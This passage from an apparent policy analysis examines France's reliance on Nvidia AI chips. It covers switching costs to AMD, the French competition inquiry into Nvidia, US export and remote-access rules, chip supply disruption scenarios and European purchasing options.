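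If AMD's less mature software gets 15% less work out of each chip, Mistral needs 18% more chips, and its saving drops to about €42 million, or €22 million after paying the engineers. If the chips last five years, each month of delay wastes €12 million of their value, so a two-month delay wipes out the remaining saving. All the inputs except the loan are invented, but the example shows why coding agents could help the hospital move off Nvidia before Mistral does, because engineers' time is the hospital's main cost of switching, while Mistral's biggest worries are efficiency and delay.

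The main risk for a customer who can't leave is a price rise. At a parliamentary hearing in May 2026, the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain cited increases of up to 800% for customers of the software company VMware after the American chip maker Broadcom bought it. Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at the French competition authority, replied without commenting on that case that companies with captive customers tend to behave this way in any market, and that the law exists to stop them when it amounts to abuse (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). Nvidia has not done anything so crude in France, and demand has been so high that it hasn't needed to.

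### The competition case

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has been looking into Nvidia for more than three years. It raided the company's French offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on Nvidia. heise online's *AI* reports that the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed this in July 2024.

France's competition authority has so far published concerns about the market, but no finding that Nvidia broke the law. Its 2024 opinion on generative AI listed possible abuse by chip suppliers first among the risks, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. Under that heading, the authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA. It also said such abuse could include restricted supply, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers,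 but did not accuse Nvidia of any of these.

On 9 July 2026 Berkani told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation". He gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Under French procedure, investigators who think they have a case send the company formal objections. The company can answer them before a separate board decides, so a fine could still be a year or more away. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $20 billion for Nvidia.

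Even a ruling against Nvidia might do little for French independence. At the May hearing, which did not deal with Nvidia, Berkani explained that a company may lawfully dominate a market it has won on merit, but may not use that power to win another, for example by forcing buyers of its best product to take its weaker ones too. The authority can fine a company for that, order it to change its conduct or, with very strong evidence, break it up. A ban on this could matter in France if Nvidia made customers take its networking equipment to get its GPUs. But competition law treats French and American companies the same way, and Berkani's deputy, Julien Neto, said that helping a small French operator challenge the American giants was outside the authority's role.

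The authority also has few staff. At the time of the hearing, it had just over 120 investigators and only four data scientists, and it had lost five posts in two years. The EU's Digital Markets Act allows faster action against powerful online platforms, but it does not cover AI chips.

Nvidia's business is changing faster than the competition case is progressing. In 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence told the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that Alphabet and Microsoft were present at every level of generative AI, while Nvidia was present at only some. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face and released more models of its own. Its financing of cloud companies that buy its chips could also expose it to a competition lawsuit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). The French authority has put access to computing power on the agenda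 for a meeting of the G7 countries' competition authorities in Paris this month. Autorité de la concurrence (2026) lists avoiding technological dependence among the aims of competition policy in AI.

### US export rules

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration decided to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to any country. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempted buyers in 18 partner countries and territories, including France.

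To qualify for the exemption, a French buyer would have had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from countries outside the list. It would also have needed American permission to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful closed models. Poland was not on the list, so Mistral would have needed Washington's consent before a Polish company could train such a model on its machines near Paris.

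Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s for the years 2025 to 2027, or up to 100,000 if their governments gave Washington certain assurances. The bureau set the limit in units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Mistral's two known purchases are equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s. If the bureau had left France off the list, Mistral alone could have used up the national allowance, unless Washington approved its data centre separately.

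French buyers never had to meet these terms. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained legally in effect, as GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explained in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). For eighteen months, the French conditions were suspended only because officials had chosen not to apply them. In January 2026 the bureau changed another part of the system in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

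The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. They remove most of the January 2025 framework, including its controls on model parameters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They add licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on to China. France is not on that list, and an ordinary French purchase for French users needs no new licence.

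The rule on remote access does reach France. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units, equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the computing power of linked sites is added together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

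Mistral has more than a hundred times that capacity. If it rented 1% of its computing capacity to a Chinese car maker for work in France, the US government would still have a say in the contract, although neither company is American. Perhaps few people in Paris object to this restriction, but it shows that the United States can regulate the use of chips that a French company already owns.

The new rules also keep an older rule for chips made abroad. If a foreign factory makes a powerful AI chip with certain American technology, software or equipment, US export law covers the chip wherever it is going. Nvidia's chips, made mostly in Taiwan, fall under this rule, as do AMD's. A European design would too if it were fast enough, because almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment.

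None of these rules is known to have stopped a delivery to France. The United States put France among its closest partners in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. A complete ban on chip exports to France is very unlikely, since it would hurt American companies and push Europe towards other suppliers. The United States is more likely to impose a condition or a delay, perhaps during a dispute over tariffs or the EU's digital laws. American policy on chip exports has changed four times in under two years, and France had no vote on any of the changes. A French negotiator who knows that a licence could take six months may make concessions before anyone makes a threat.

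Nvidia could do little to protect its French customers, because it needs Washington's goodwill. The November rule was the first policy response to the spying allegations around Huang (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A week after the rule's release, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back as chief executive, although its chair had said days earlier that it did not intend to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*). Huang can therefore keep the promises he made in Europe. But Nvidia consulted the government about its own chief executive, so it is unlikely to defy Washington over a shipment to Dunkirk.

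### Three interruptions

Mistral needed ten months to get from ordering its first machines to running them, even with a willing supplier. Designing a new AI chip takes several years. If only Nvidia stopped selling, AMD's existing chips could be a substitute, but AMD would still need production capacity at TSMC, much of which other customers have reserved. If the US government stopped Nvidia's sales, it could stop AMD's too. France would then have to rely on the equipment it had already installed, and how long that lasted would depend on what had been cut off.

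| Time since the interruption | New chips stop | Software updates stop | American frontier models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Users notice nothing | Users notice nothing | Services built on them fail or change model |
| One month | Builders postpone openings | Known security flaws begin to pile up | Most simple uses work again |
| One year | France has a much smaller share of world compute | Many new models run badly or not at all | Demanding uses may still be worse |

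If new chip deliveries stopped for a year, Mistral's cloud, Jean Zay and the hospitals' servers would keep working, but France's share of world compute would shrink. A share of 0.7% would fall to 0.35% if world compute doubled that year, or to about 0.2% if it grew 3.3 times, the recent annual rate. Some machines would also break. If 5% of Mistral's 31,800 GPUs failed and it had no spares, it would end the year with about 30,200.

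A hospital could manage with that for years. Mistral would have to train its next model on last year's machines against competitors with two or three times as many, and better software could make up only part of the difference. It could rent GPUs in another country if the ban covered only deliveries to France, but Washington has now shown that it can also restrict remote access. Owners of half-finished data centres would be in trouble sooner than Mistral. A developer who had borrowed €1 billion at 6% for an empty building would pay €60 million in interest that year and collect no rent.

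If Nvidia stopped updating its software, AI models already running on its GPUs would give the same answers the next day. The installed version of CUDA doesn't expire, and Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no kill switch. But some of the business software that Nvidia sells by subscription would become unusable when the subscription ran out.

Without updates from Nvidia, the risk would grow with each newly discovered flaw. Nvidia's drivers have deep access to the machine, so an attacker who found a hole in one could do serious damage. Within weeks or months, careful operators would cut their machines off from the internet or from one another, which is easy for a hospital's own server but very hard for a public cloud. After six months to a year, new open models would start to arrive with kernels that needed a newer CUDA. French engineers could rewrite some of these kernels, and PyTorch is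 open source, but Nvidia keeps the chip's low-level software secret. Any new generation of GPUs would be useless without new drivers. Losing updates would therefore harm a cloud company that rents to strangers more than losing deliveries would, while the opposite would be true for a ministry with one stable model.

**American frontier models become unavailable.** This is the only one of the three interruptions with a precedent. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received a US order. A French company using such a model over the internet would lose it within hours. If its programmers had planned for this, they could send the requests to Mistral or to a downloaded model the same day. They would then need weeks to rewrite instructions and check the results. A medical product might need months, because its maker would have to show again that it was safe. The new chatbot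 for state employees should keep working if it uses a French model.

French GPUs could handle ordinary questions, but agents would be a problem. At 10¹⁴ operations per answer, a tenth of Mistral's machines could in theory produce about 40 answers a day for every person in France. Real machines would produce considerably fewer, but people don't ask that many questions. A coding agent that handles 100 million tokens in a day uses as much computing as 200,000 of those answers, so the same machines could support fewer than 14,000 such agents. French software companies would have to ration them, and the models would be weaker than the ones they used before.

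This case supports buying from Nvidia. Without Nvidia's chips in France, French users would have no hardware of their own on which to run a replacement model. Buying the chips makes France depend more on American hardware but less on American models. That is a good trade for most users, but less so for a company like Mistral, which would have trained its own models anyway.

### Nvidia's sovereign package

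At its Berlin conference in October, Nvidia offered its chips together with a new family of open-weight models, which Basu describes as a "full-stack" option for sovereign AI. The family includes models for language, robotics, biology and quantum computing. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, says organisations can adapt the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Nvidia also introduced a reference design for AI agents, which combines GPUs, central processors, networking processors and security software that monitors and restricts the agents (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC*).

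This is attractive for a small country or a hospital group without specialists, which would get a working system from one supplier, keep its data at home and own the machines. But some parts would be harder to replace than others. An open-weight model can move to AMD's chips in days or weeks. Networking equipment stays until the operator replaces the cabinets. Security software that supervises every agent may be the hardest to remove, because the customer would build its own rules and procedures around it. A French buyer could sensibly take Nvidia's models and GPUs and get the supervising software elsewhere.

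The meaning of "sovereign" also depends on the audience. Six weeks after Berlin, at its Washington conference, NVIDIA (2026) announced more open models "to advance U.S. technology leadership". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the slogan there was "own your own intelligence" and links it to the new export controls. The two messages are compatible if American leadership means that other countries build on American technology, but that aim differs from Macron's.

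Nvidia's defenders can reply that Nvidia and France depend on each other. Nvidia needs customers outside the United States and China, and any government considering the sovereign package would notice if Nvidia mistreated the country that had praised it most warmly. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to treat France well.

A break would hurt France more than Nvidia, though. Mistral's 31,800 Nvidia GPUs are nearly all of its known chips. At $60,000 each, they cost about $1.9 billion, spread over more than a year, which is less than 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Nvidia's need for customers protects France from bad treatment by the company, especially while other governments are watching, but it would not stop an order from Washington.

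### What France could do about it

Buying AMD's chips is the quickest way to reduce high prices and lock-in. The French state already has engineers who run large AMD systems, and it could make better use of their skills. It could require every model it helps fund to come with a version tested on a second maker's chips. This adds little work for a team that plans for it from the start, and French hospitals could then compare the makers' prices when they next buy servers. But AMD offers no protection against US export rules, for the reasons given above.

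Google's and Amazon's chips have the same weakness, and customers mostly rent them inside those companies' clouds. A French hospital that moved from its own Nvidia server to Google's cloud would no longer depend on CUDA, but US authorities could demand its records under the CLOUD Act. These chips are more useful to France indirectly, because they compete with Nvidia for large customers and may hold its prices down.

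European chip designs would give France more independence, but only slowly and in part. Among French companies, SiPearl designs central processors for supercomputers and VSORA designs chips for running AI models. Neither makes a product that could replace Nvidia's GPUs for training, and both rely on TSMC to make their chips. France's 2025 plans included €25 million for chips and related software, less than Nvidia was then spending on research in a single day. A European chip for inference is more promising than one for training, since moving a finished model to different chips is much easier than moving a training run. Berkani similarly suggested in May that it might be wiser to concentrate on digital markets that are still open than on those that have already closed.

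Europe has leverage over the chip industry because TSMC cannot print its most advanced chips without machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is Mistral's largest outside investor. This should make Washington hesitate before a serious quarrel. But using that leverage would mean cutting off TSMC, which makes Europe's own chips, and the machines TSMC already has would keep working for some time, like the GPUs in France.

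New chips lose value too quickly to be worth stockpiling in bulk. If France bought 10,000 GPUs at $60,000 each and left them in a warehouse while they depreciated by 30% a year, they would lose $180 million of their value in the first year. Installing and using them immediately is a better precaution. A small stock of spares is still worth keeping. Enough GPUs to replace 5% of Mistral's would cost about $95 million and keep its cloud at full size through a year without deliveries. Copies of the most useful models and current software should come first, since they cost almost nothing by comparison.

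France would gain the most bargaining power by buying jointly with other European countries. If the EU built all its planned AI Factories and gigafactories at full size, it would need the equivalent of about 390,000 GB200s. At the price Mistral paid for its GB300s, they would cost about $23 billion, or about a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue. A buyer of that size could demand spare parts, a fixed place in the queue, several years of guaranteed software updates and networking that works with other makers' chips. It could also reserve perhaps 30% of the order for Nvidia's competitors, which would give them a reason to improve their software for European users.

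So far, European governments have mostly negotiated with Nvidia on their own. *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Germany signed its own deal in Berlin within a week of Macron's meeting with Huang. Separate deals are quicker and let each leader be photographed with Huang. But they also let Nvidia bargain with each government separately, even though Paris and Berlin had agreed on a common definition of digital sovereignty only four months earlier.
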